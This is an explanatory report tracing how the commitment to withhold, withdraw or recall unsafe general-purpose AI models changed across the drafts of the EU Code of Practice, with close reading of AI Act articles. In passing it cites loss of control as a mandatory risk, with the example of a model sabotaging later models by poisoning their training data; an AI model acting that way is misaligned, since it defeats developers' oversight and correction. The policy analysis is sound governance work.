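# How the commitment to withhold unsafe models changed across drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

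## What the Code is, and what withholding, withdrawing and recalling a model mean

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. It appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) presents it as a tool to help industry comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most capable models.

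A company that signs the safety and security chapter promises, among other things, to keep a model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it when its risks are unacceptable. This report examines what that promise requires and how it reached its present wording. It compares the final Code with the three earlier versions listed in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), which date from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. All four texts have a passage on when a company may not develop a model further, release it or keep it available, which this report calls the withholding provision.

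### The models, and the duty in Article 55

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The term therefore excludes many harms from AI, including those caused by faults that older or weaker models share.

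According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a model can enter the class by having high-impact capabilities or by being designated by the Commission. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation). *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the full text by one of its drafters, includes a statement by the experts who wrote the safety and security chapter. In July 2025, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the class. They had assumed while drafting that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, and they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

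Article 55(1) of the Act (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these providers to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also track and report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

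None of these is a duty to withhold a model. Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a release becomes unlawful, and it does not contain the words "acceptable", "withdraw" or "recall". The Code's drafters had to derive a duty to withhold from the verb "mitigate". The risks that a provider must mitigate include those that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. If a company has tried filters, refusal training and access controls, and the risk from release is still too high, the only mitigation left is not to release the model. The final Code explicitly relies on Article 55 for this. Zacherl's copy gives Article 55(1) as the legal basis for Commitment 4, on deciding whether to proceed, and the commitment covers the same stages of development, placing on the market and use.

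However, this derivation has a weak point. Mitigating a risk ordinarily means reducing it, so a company could argue that it has complied with Article 55 once it has reduced a risk as far as it reasonably can, however much risk remains. The article does not define how much remaining risk is too much. The drafters therefore had to set both a threshold and a consequence for crossing it, and they tried to do so in every version of the withholding provision.

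The legal basis is least certain during development. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the definition may exclude a model that a company has trained but not yet released, yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duty to models that a company intends to sell, including during their development. Whether the duty covers a powerful model that a company only ever uses in-house would still be open to dispute.

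### Why the detail is in a code

The AI Act is a product safety law, and such laws usually work through harmonised standards. The legislature sets a broad requirement, European standardisation bodies turn it into technical rules, and a company that follows the rules is presumed to comply with the law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, gives three reasons why lawmakers did not rely on standards for general-purpose models. The field of AI safety was young, few companies had the expertise to manage such models, and the requirements had to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, far less time than standardisation takes. Lawmakers instead chose co-regulation, in which companies, independent experts and civil society work out the practices together. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code to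 demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the drawing up of codes. It must aim for codes that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. These must be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. Article 56 contains no more direct instruction on withholding than this. Proportionality can justify keeping a model off the market where the possible harm is grave, but a company can also cite it to argue against doing so where a lesser safeguard would be enough.

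Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself, through implementing acts, if the drafters could not finish a code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Without an agreed code, providers might therefore have faced Commission rules and not just the text of Article 55.

The legal background has changed little since. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 55 and replaced one paragraph of Article 56. The older paragraph, which CSIS quotes, allowed an implementing act to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The new paragraph omits this provision and requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its assessment of their adequacy.

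Article 56 provides for codes made up of commitments or measures, with key performance indicators (KPIs) where appropriate, and the drafts kept these terms. A Commitment is a general promise, Measures are the steps that carry it out, and KPIs were meant to track those steps. According to CSIS, the first draft left KPIs to later versions. The final Code has only Commitments and Measures.

### Placing on the market, withdrawal and recall

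The final withholding provision uses terms from EU product law, and Article 3 of the Act defines most of them.

| Term | Point in Article 3 | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | 10 | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | Supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge |
| Placing on the market | 9 | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | The first making available on the EU market |
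| Withdrawal | 17 | AI systems | Any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market |
| Recall | 16 | AI systems | Any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable its use |

A free release can count as placing a model on the market, so a provider cannot avoid the provision by giving the model away in the course of its business. "The market" means the EU market, so a company that sells a model in the United States and Japan but keeps it out of Europe has not placed it on the market in the Act's sense.

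Unlike the other two terms, withdrawal and recall are defined only for AI systems. A system is the working product, such as a chatbot with its interface, while the model is the trained component inside it. In the Act's preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* states that the notion of a general-purpose model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". The Code does not fill the gap, since the glossary in Zacherl's copy defers to Article 3 for any term defined there and has no entry for "withdraw" or "recall". Lawmakers amended other parts of Article 3 in 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks the amendments, shows both definitions unchanged. Elsewhere, the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that does not comply, but it does not define either word for models.

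How much the difference between withdrawing and recalling a model matters depends on how the company distributes it. Many providers keep the model on their own servers and let customers' software send requests to it through an application programming interface (API). If such a provider switches off access, it stops further supply and disables existing use at the same time, so the difference doesn't matter in that case.

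If a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free to download, withdrawing the model would mean taking down the files. Recalling it would mean reaching copies on other people's machines, which the provider has no technical means of deleting. The definition of recall for systems depends on what a measure *aims* to achieve, so a public appeal to delete all copies might qualify as a recall even if most copies remained. Such an appeal might still not satisfy the Code, because the final text also requires the signatory to ensure that the risks are and remain acceptable.

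The Act calls companies that build products on another company's model downstream providers, but it defines recall by reference to deployers, who use a finished system under their own authority. Article 3 does not specify whether a company that recalls a model must get it back only from the downstream providers it supplied, or must also deal with the products already in their customers' hands. It is also not entirely clear what counts as "the model". In the Code's glossary, the word refers to whichever versions the context requires, and for risk assessment it generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk. A signatory could plausibly withdraw one version and keep selling another with stronger safeguards.

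The most natural reading applies the two definitions to models by analogy. Withdrawing a model then means ceasing to supply it, and recalling it means getting back, or putting out of service, what users already have. The Code's recitals support this reading, because in them signatories accept that the Code's terms should be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This is still an interpretation, and a company in dispute with the AI Office over downloaded copies could contest it.

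### Who wrote the Code, and when

The Commission did not draft the Code itself. The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts held the pen, with comments from companies, academics, civil-society organisations and member states. Lacourt (2024), in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that expertise, experience and independence guided the choice, along with a balance of gender and geography. The groups divided the work as follows:

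- Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert.
- Working Group 2 dealt with the identification and assessment of systemic risks, under Matthias Samwald.
- Working Group 3 dealt with technical risk mitigation, under Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning.
- Working Group 4 dealt with internal risk management and governance, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

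A decision to withhold a model involves the work of three of these groups, because it requires a way to measure the risk, a rule for responding to it and someone at the company with the authority to act. CSIS found that the first draft included the possibility of not deploying a model among the technical mitigations, which Bengio's group was responsible for. By July 2025, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 were jointly responsible for a single safety and security chapter.

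The timetable was tight from the start. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, after an opening plenary on 30 September. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gave 28 November as the deadline for comments and May 2025 as the date for the final document. The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed, and the third on 11 March 2025. Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the drafters missed that date by more than two months, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. The final text came out on 10 July, four months after the third draft. This was the longest interval in the process, and it left only 23 days before the obligations in Article 55 began to apply.

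### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory applies the withholding provision through two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the signatory assesses and manages systemic risk across its models. In the final Code, the Framework contains the signatory's risk tiers (levels of risk defined by what a model can do), the acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and an outline of the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory must approve its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

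The Safety and Security Model Report, which the first draft called a Safety and Security Report, covers a single model. In it, the company justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how it decided to go ahead. The company sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The company can therefore release the model without waiting for the Office's approval.

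## The first and second drafts, November and December 2024: companies write their own conditions for stopping

In the first two drafts, the withholding provision requires a company to set out in its Framework the conditions under which it will stop developing a model, keep it from users or take it out of service. The drafters left the content of those conditions largely to the company. Neither draft bound anyone, since companies could sign only the final Code, but the two texts were the starting point for later versions. The drafters changed a good deal of the provision in the five weeks between the first draft and the second.

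### Measure 14 of the first draft

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has a different hierarchy from the later texts, with general promises called Measures and the steps beneath them called Sub-Measures. Under Measure 14, signatories promise to set up a process for deciding "whether to proceed or not" with developing and deploying a model. They must describe this process in the Framework and base it on the findings in the model's Safety and Security Report.

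Under Sub-Measure 9.3, a company sorts dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", and at least one tier must mark the level at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". Measure 12 then requires the company to match each tier with safeguards that should, at a minimum, keep risk below the intolerable level. Measure 14 covers cases where those safeguards fall short.

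Sub-Measure 14.1 requires the Framework to include the conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed", or under which an existing model "will be removed from deployment or deleted". The company applies these conditions to the risk that remains after it has put its safeguards in place.

Deletion is much more drastic than removal because a company that removes a model from deployment still has its parameters, and could use them in-house, release them later or have them stolen. Deleting every copy rules out all of this, but the draft does not describe any situation that would call for it. Because the wording is "removed from deployment or deleted", a company could have written a Framework that never mentions deletion.

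Sub-Measure 14.2 requires the Framework to explain when work can continue on a model that would otherwise have to stop. The draft's two examples are better safety and security mitigations and "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". The second would have let a company go ahead with the risk unchanged if it could argue that the benefits were worth it. For instance, a company might have argued that a model's value for drug discovery outweighed some added risk of biological attack. The draft requires the rigour of such an analysis to match the severity of the risk, and Sub-Measure 13.5 requires the company to include in its report any analysis it used to justify a deployment. But Measure 14 does not set a method for weighing benefits against risks or give the AI Office the power to reject the result.

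This route is also hard to reconcile with Measure 12, which requires safeguards to at least keep risk below an intolerable level. A cost-benefit analysis could allow a company to proceed with a model whose safeguards have failed to do that. The two provisions could be consistent if the analysis applied only to risks below the intolerable tier, but the text contains no such limit.

Sub-Measure 14.3 requires the Framework to explain when decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", giving the AI Office as an example. This could simply require disclosure, so that a company with no outside involvement would only have to say so. It could also presuppose that some models will need someone's permission. Other parts of the draft somewhat support the second reading. Sub-Measure 20.3 has companies send their reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain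 to", and Sub-Measure 17.1 requires sufficient testing by independent experts before deployment, possibly by the AI Office itself. None of these provisions allows the AI Office to refuse a release, so they do not create a licensing system, though a cautious company lawyer might have read them as a step toward one.

The experts attached boxes of open questions to many parts of the draft, though not to Measure 14 itself. Under Sub-Measure 9.3, they asked what the tiers of severity should be and whether a standard was already forming. They had therefore written a rule for stopping before they knew what level of risk should trigger it.

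### Commitment 13 of the second draft

The drafters received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). In the second draft, Measures became Commitments, with Measure 14 becoming Commitment 13, and Sub-Measures became Measures. The second draft also included the first examples of key performance indicators (KPIs).

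Commitment 13 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) opens with the purpose of "mitigating residual risks where safety and security mitigations are insufficient". Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. The draft thus treats holding a model back as another form of mitigation, which fits the duty to "mitigate" in Article 55. Companies must now establish a process for deciding "whether and how to proceed", where the first draft had only "whether to proceed or not". The added "how" allows limited releases. The Framework must also describe how staff escalate a decision within the company, up to and including its management body.

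Measure 13.1 requires the Framework to detail conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed due to insufficient mitigations". Mitigations are insufficient if they fail to keep risk below an unacceptable level, or if they fail to deal "appropriately" with a risk that is already below that level. The second ground is new and potentially broad. A company would also have needed a stopping condition for a moderately risky model with careless safeguards. But the draft does not define "appropriately", so each company would have decided for itself when safeguards were careless enough to require stopping.

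The same Measure covers models already in use. The Framework must describe a process for "de-deploying" a model (taking it out of service) and falling back on another one if monitoring or a new risk assessment makes this necessary. The term "de-deploying" does not come from the AI Act. A company that runs its models on its own servers could do this by moving customers to an older version. The fallback matters because a company whose customers depend on a single model has a strong reason to leave it running.

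This process applies only "where not openly released". The exception makes sense for copies that users have already downloaded, but it also frees the provider from planning for steps it could still take, such as taking down the files or warning users. For an openly released model, the Framework therefore only has to contain stopping conditions that apply before release, when the provider knows least about how people will use the model.

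The provision no longer mentions deletion. Measure 6.5 requires the company to keep protecting a model against theft for as long as the Act classes it as one with systemic risk, which implies that the model continues to exist after it is retired from the market.

Measure 13.2 covers how a company resumes work after deciding to stop. The Framework must describe a process in which the company first implements appropriate mitigations and then carries out any risk assessments necessary "to demonstrate that systemic risks are kept below an unacceptable level". The company must also show that risks below that level are appropriately mitigated. It can no longer resume on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. This is stricter, because a company that has stopped must now do something about the risk before it can continue.

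Elsewhere, the draft only encourages companies to consider benefits, including those of deploying a model (Measure 5.3) and those that mitigations would sacrifice (Measure 11.2). On the most natural reading, benefits can affect how a company treats risks below the unacceptable level, but they cannot replace the demonstration in Measure 13.2. A company could, however, consider benefits when it sets the unacceptable level in its Framework, and it would then not need to weigh them again when a particular model is ready for release.

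**Measure 13.3** requires the Framework to explain "whether and how" the company will release models in stages. The draft gives six examples:

- giving API access only to vetted users
- widening access gradually on the basis of risk assessments
- starting with a closed release before any open one
- logging use and safety concerns
- setting criteria for moving from one stage to the next
- keeping the ability to restrict access

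All six examples are optional, and the word "whether" means a company can state that it does not stage its releases. But the Measure does allow for an outcome between release and refusal, in which a company could let a few hundred vetted specialists use a model that it considers too dangerous for the public. A company cannot follow the sixth example once it has released a model openly, so the third matters more for open developers.

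Measure 13.4 settles the ambiguity about outside permission, because it expressly does not require companies to involve anyone or obtain authorisation. Companies must disclose in their Framework "if and when" external actors, including governments, have input into decisions, particularly where unacceptable risks are involved. For this input, the Measure requires only "transparency around its presence or absence", so a company could comply with one sentence stating that its executives decide alone.

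The drafters' note on the changes seems to make this modest duty narrower than the Measure does. They wrote that "we only require description if such input is required", which suggests that a company with no outside involvement could stay silent. But the Measure also requires such a company to disclose that it had none, and as the operative text it would presumably have prevailed over an explanatory note.

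The note lists two major changes from the first draft: more detail on the decision process, including staged deployment, and the clarification about outside input. It does not mention that the drafters dropped deletion and the cost-benefit route. Both changes affect when a company may keep or release a dangerous model more directly than the staging examples do.

### What would trigger a stop

Commitment 13 depends on an unacceptable level of risk that each company has to define under Measure 4.2. The company's Framework must describe and justify risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one unacceptable tier. The draft's taxonomy makes five risks compulsory: offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. Every signatory would therefore have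 needed at least five unacceptable tiers, and more if it identified further risks.

The company may define a tier by what the model can do, by a harmful scenario, by the amount of harm it expects, by the scale and type of use, or by a mixture of these. If it defines a tier by a capability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, it can test the model for that capability, and outsiders can repeat the test. An estimate of expected harm depends on assumptions about attackers, defences and victims, so two careful analysts could differ widely. The draft asks for a scale that is comparable across companies "where possible", but in December 2024 the text did not include one.

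A KPI accompanying the Measure tracks the percentage of identified risks for which the company has defined an unacceptable tier and explained its choice, with a target of 100%. It does not measure whether the tiers are set at sensible levels. A company could set all five at the level of a world-ending catastrophe and still reach the target.

A company does not necessarily have to stop when its model reaches an unacceptable tier. It may define the tier by the level of risk without safeguards, and Measure 4.3 then requires it to justify why it expects its mitigations to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, with a margin of safety. Under Commitment 9, the company compares its assessment of the model with the tiers and also assesses the risk that remains after mitigation. It can release the model if filters and access controls bring the risk below the unacceptable level, but must stop if they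 do not.

Measure 4.3 also requires the Framework to state, where appropriate, that mitigations "do not yet exist for a given risk tier". The first draft had a similar provision in Sub-Measure 12.3. Read with Measure 13.1, this means that if a tier is unacceptable and no mitigation exists, a model that reaches it ought to meet any condition for stopping written in good faith. The KPI for Measure 4.3 counts such a statement as equal to a description of mitigations, again with a target of 100%. This is sensible because a company then has no reason to invent a safeguard to improve its score.

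The company must look for these triggers at several points in a model's life. Under Measure 4.4, it estimates when it expects to reach each tier, so that it can anticipate a stop. During training, Measure 6.2 requires it to assess risk at preset milestones, for example at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods). If the results suggest that the model is approaching a high tier, the company must gather more evidence before it passes the next milestone. Training may have to wait, and this is the closest the draft comes to requiring a pause during development. Measure 6.3 requires another assessment before deployment, even if the model will only be used inside the company.

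Measure 6.4 requires companies to reassess a model at least every six months after release. They must do so sooner if circumstances change in a major way, such as after a serious incident, if they have major reasons to doubt their previous results, or if there is a breakthrough in the science of evaluation. Under two KPIs, companies should repeat all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months, and half of those relevant to lower tiers. These assessments could trigger the process for de-deploying a model. A model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its parameters, as users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so an earlier assessment may no longer be accurate.

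### Describing a condition and acting on it

All four Measures under Commitment 13 begin by committing signatories to "detailing in their Framework" certain information, but none contains a promise to stop. If Commitment 13 stood alone, a company could write a strict condition for stopping, find that its new model met the condition, release the model anyway, and still comply with all four Measures.

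Under Commitment 4 of the second draft, signatories commit to "adopting, implementing, and making available to the AI Office" a Framework that applies to every model with systemic risk that they develop or deploy. A company that writes "we will not release a model under condition X" in its Framework and then releases one under that condition has not implemented the Framework. Measure 7 of the first draft also commits signatories to "adopting, implementing, and making available" the document. Both drafts therefore create a duty to stop, but only indirectly, and that duty can be no stricter than the condition the company has written.

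The drafters could have drawn on a more direct promise. In May 2024, 16 companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the extreme, these companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. In its press release, the UK government described this as a promise for "the most extreme circumstances". The promise concerns what companies do, so a company that broke it could not defend itself by saying that it had described its conditions properly. Measure 13.4 cites the Seoul document as the source of its rule on disclosing outside involvement, but Commitment 13 does not include the Seoul sentence on not deploying.

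The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Seoul companies also set their own thresholds, although with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Their promise was also voluntary, with no regulator to enforce it, whereas the Code was meant to help companies demonstrate compliance with a law. But the Seoul wording is stronger, because it states the threshold and the consequence together. The final Code moves in that direction. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, summarises it as requiring signatories to assess whether risks are acceptable before deployment.

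The second draft has one other possible source of a duty to stop. Commitment 11 commits signatories to implementing safety mitigations that are proportional to the risks "and reducing risks to acceptable levels". If no filter or training method reduces the risks that far, a company could keep this commitment only by limiting access to the model or not releasing it, and Measure 11.1 lists restrictions on deployment among the mitigations to consider. The AI Office could have used Commitment 11 against a company whose Framework contained a gap. It would have been much less useful against a company whose tiers were too lenient, because the company's own tiers determine what is acceptable.

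Suppose a company's Framework defines the unacceptable tier for cyber offence as a model that can shut down an entire country's electricity grid with no human help. The Framework commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches this tier after mitigation. The company then builds a model that can break into hospital networks when a moderately skilled criminal directs it, and the company's filters stop only some of these attempts. The model cannot shut down a national grid, so the main stopping condition is not met, and the company releases it while following its Framework as written.

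The AI Office could still have objected. It could have claimed, under the second ground in Measure 13.1, that the company had not appropriately mitigated a risk below the unacceptable level. It could also have attacked the tier itself. Measure 4.2 requires the choice of tiers to align with best practice and to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. Under the preamble to this part of the draft, signatories interpret all their commitments as intended to ensure "the most effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". A threshold that leaves out attacks on hospitals is difficult to defend on that basis. But all these arguments concern the quality of the Framework. The AI Office would have had to show that a better-informed or more careful company would have drawn the line elsewhere, and experts can disagree about that.

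Suppose a competitor has set a stricter condition and will not deploy any model that gives a moderately skilled criminal substantial help with attacks on critical infrastructure. If it releases a similar model, the AI Office can easily establish the breach from the Framework and the test results alone. The more cautious company therefore faces a clearer charge than the lenient one. Rules of this kind give lawyers good reason to advise their clients to set stopping conditions that their models will never meet.

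As a partial check on companies, Commitment 15 of the draft requires them to assess at least every six months whether their Framework is adequate. One proposed KPI is whether the Framework is comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of competitors with similar risks. But a company's own staff may carry out the assessment. The company also assesses whether a model adhered to the Framework, but only six months after placing the model on the market. If the company had ignored its own stopping condition, the model would already have been released by the time of this formal check.

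A company could also rewrite a condition that was about to become inconvenient. Measure 19.2 required it to give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming an update, but it did not need the Office's consent. The strongest basis for objecting would have been Measure 4.6, which committed signatories to making their Framework more effective over time. A company that loosened a condition a week before a release would have struggled to call that an improvement, unless it had new evidence that the old condition was too strict.

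### The report behind the decision

Whether a company has kept to its conditions depends on what it knew when it decided. Sub-Measure 13.8 of the first draft, headed "Equivalency", required any report that a company shared with the AI Office to be "the same as what is used internally for a development or deployment decision". If the company's researchers had warned executives in that report that a safeguard failed in a third of tests, the AI Office would have seen the warning too.

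The second draft drops this requirement. In a note to Commitment 5, the drafters explained that some respondents had called it onerous and argued that it would harm internal decision-making. The drafters suggested, for example, that it could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff researched systemic risks. This concern is plausible, because a company that must give a regulator every document behind a decision has an incentive to control what its researchers write down, and perhaps what they investigate. If they examine its models less closely, the company is less likely to discover that it should stop.

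But the change also removes a safeguard against a company giving its executives a frank memo and the AI Office a more reassuring report. The replacement, Measure 5.3, requires the Model Report to include "the reasoning and information used to justify a deployment decision". The report must clearly explain how the evidence supports the company's safety claims and state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. A company could justify deployment, for example, by showing that its mitigations reduce the risk below the unacceptable tier. How much of the old rule survives depends on the meaning of "used". If it refers to the reasoning that decided the matter at the time, the company must include the evidence its executives relied on. If it covers any reasoning that supports the decision, the company can write its justification afterwards and omit the doubts.

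One of the proposed KPIs under Commitment 14 is close to the reverse of the old rule. It would give the part of the management body that supervises the company access to at least all the information that the company documents for the AI Office or national authorities, but it would not ensure that these regulators see everything the directors see.

The second draft also changed the report's role and deadline. In the first draft, the report was to "form the basis of any development and deployment decisions", and the company had to send it to the AI Office before the decision. In the second draft, the Model Report documented the company's justification, and under Measure 19.4 it was due by the time the model went on the market. The drafters explained that an earlier deadline might have suggested a need for approval, and they only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks in advance.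 Measure 6.3 still required a company to document its evidence fully in a Model Report before deploying a model, but the AI Office might only have received the report on the day of release.

The second draft also required the report for fewer models. The first draft required one for any model with systemic risk that a company developed, while Commitment 5 of the second draft required one for each such model that a company placed on the EU market. A company that found a model's risks unacceptable and never released it would thus have owed the AI Office no report under that Commitment. The AI Office would have received the reasons for every release, but would not routinely have learned when a stopping condition had kept a model off the market.

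## The third draft, March 2025: the decision is tied to risk acceptance criteria

In the third draft, a company decides whether to withhold a model by comparing the model's risks with its systemic risk acceptance criteria. The company writes these criteria in advance to define when it will consider a risk acceptable. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the draft as the start of the last drafting round.

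Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also moves the withholding provision to a new Commitment II.5, "Systemic risk acceptance determination", which merges two commitments from the second draft. Commitment 9 had required a company to assess whether its risks were acceptable, and Commitment 13 had required it to describe when it would stop. The new commitment covers both the assessment and what the company does about the result.

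### What it means to "inform" a decision

Under Commitment II.5, signatories compare their risk analysis with their "pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria" to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable. They promise to use the result "to inform the decision" on whether to go ahead with developing the model, making it available on the market or using it.

At a minimum, the company has to compare the risks with its criteria before it decides, and whoever decides has to consider the result. A board that approved a release before the risk analysis was finished would break the commitment. Because the criteria are "pre-defined", the company also cannot write them to fit the results. But a decision can be informed by the comparison and still go against it, so a board could note that a risk exceeded the company's criteria, weigh this against a rival's upcoming launch, and approve the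 release anyway.

The draft also uses "inform" in this weak sense elsewhere. Measure II.1.4 requires the Framework to describe if and when input from outside actors will inform decisions, and under Measure II.8.2 the Model Report states whether and how external assessors informed a release. In both cases the company can still reject the advice. The stated purpose of the comparison is to ensure "proportionality" between risks and mitigations, which suggests adjusting the safeguards more than refusing a release.

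However, the sentence containing "inform" ends with "as specified in the Measures for this Commitment", and the Measures are more demanding. A lawyer would normally read the general promise in light of the specific Measures, so a company could not safely rely on the word "inform" alone.

### From unacceptable tiers to acceptance criteria

The second draft relied on tiers that describe levels of risk, with at least one unacceptable tier for each risk. The third draft kept the tiers but made them part of broader acceptance criteria. These criteria are rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and they can combine several tiers with other considerations.

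Measure II.1.2 requires the Framework to contain criteria for every systemic risk the company identifies. Tiers are compulsory for only four types of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The second draft also listed large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters explained that other laws or parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the risks they had listed. A company that identified discrimination as a systemic risk of its model would still need a criterion for it, but would not have to define tiers.

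The compulsory tiers must be measurable, and at least one tier for each type of risk must be unacceptable, "particularly in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". The draft illustrates two ways of using such a tier, while noting that it does not endorse the content of either example:

- **Cyber offence.** The tier is a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The company must not let a model reach this tier without adequate security.
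- **Loss of control.** The tier is a model that sabotages the development and use of later models, for instance by poisoning their training data. The company must prevent any model from reaching it, and the mitigations serve to keep models below the tier.

Measure II.1.2 also requires the company to describe how it would judge a model's risk unacceptable "independently of" its unacceptable tiers. This partly addresses the problem of a company that sets its unacceptable cyber tier at a national blackout and then releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, because the company would now need another way to recognise an unacceptable cyber risk. But it would still choose that method itself, and could choose a lenient one.

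Measure II.4.1 requires the company to estimate a model's risk in terms that it can compare with its criteria. For the four compulsory types of risk, the company must also make its best efforts to use quantitative indicators that track progress towards each tier. For example, if a tier refers to automating cyberattacks, an indicator might be the share of realistic attack tasks that the model completes unaided.

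The company must also leave a safety margin, as in the second draft. Measure II.4.12 of the third draft lists what the margin should cover, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the inaccuracy of similar assessments in the past, and improvements to the model after release. For example, if a company treated a 50% success rate on its attack tasks as unacceptable and set a margin of ten percentage points, it would also have to treat a model that scored 42% as unacceptable. The draft does not set the size of the margin, and it allows a qualitative one where the company cannot calculate a number.

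The third draft no longer calls for different companies' tiers to be comparable. The drafters removed a reference to a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers differently. The criteria must instead align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, or with AI Office guidance where it exists. Without a common scale, it would have been harder to use one company's stopping point to show that another's was too high.

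### What the company does with the result

Commitment II.5 has three Measures, which lead to the following outcomes.

| Situation | What the company must do | Are restriction, withdrawal or recall named? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptable (Measure II.5.1) | Determine whether the remaining risk still warrants more mitigation before proceeding | No |
| Risk unacceptable, model not yet on the market (Measure II.5.2) | Bring the risk to an acceptable level, for example by adding mitigations or not making the model available | No, but non-release is |
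| Risk unacceptable, model already on the market (Measure II.5.2) | Bring the risk to an acceptable level by restricting supply, withdrawing or recalling the model, or addressing the risk in another way | Yes, all three |
| Company proceeds (Measure II.5.3) | Use best efforts to develop and release the model in stages, as necessary | Only restriction of access, as an example of good practice |

Measure II.5.2 adds the duty that was missing from the second draft. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it "shall take appropriate steps" to reduce that risk until it is acceptable. Following the relevant steps in its Framework is now only the minimum, so a company with a vague Framework could no longer use it to defend inaction. The company could still benefit from lenient criteria, because it uses them to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

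The Measure prescribes a result and lets the company choose the means. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, similarly describes the draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. For an unreleased model, the Measure lists adding mitigations and not releasing as examples, introduced by "e.g." It also requires the company to repeat the risk analysis and the acceptance decision before proceeding, and if the risk is still unacceptable, the same duty applies again. A company that follows the Measure therefore cannot release the model until its own criteria are met, which makes it hard to read "e.g." as permission to do something else, such as releasing the model with a warning.

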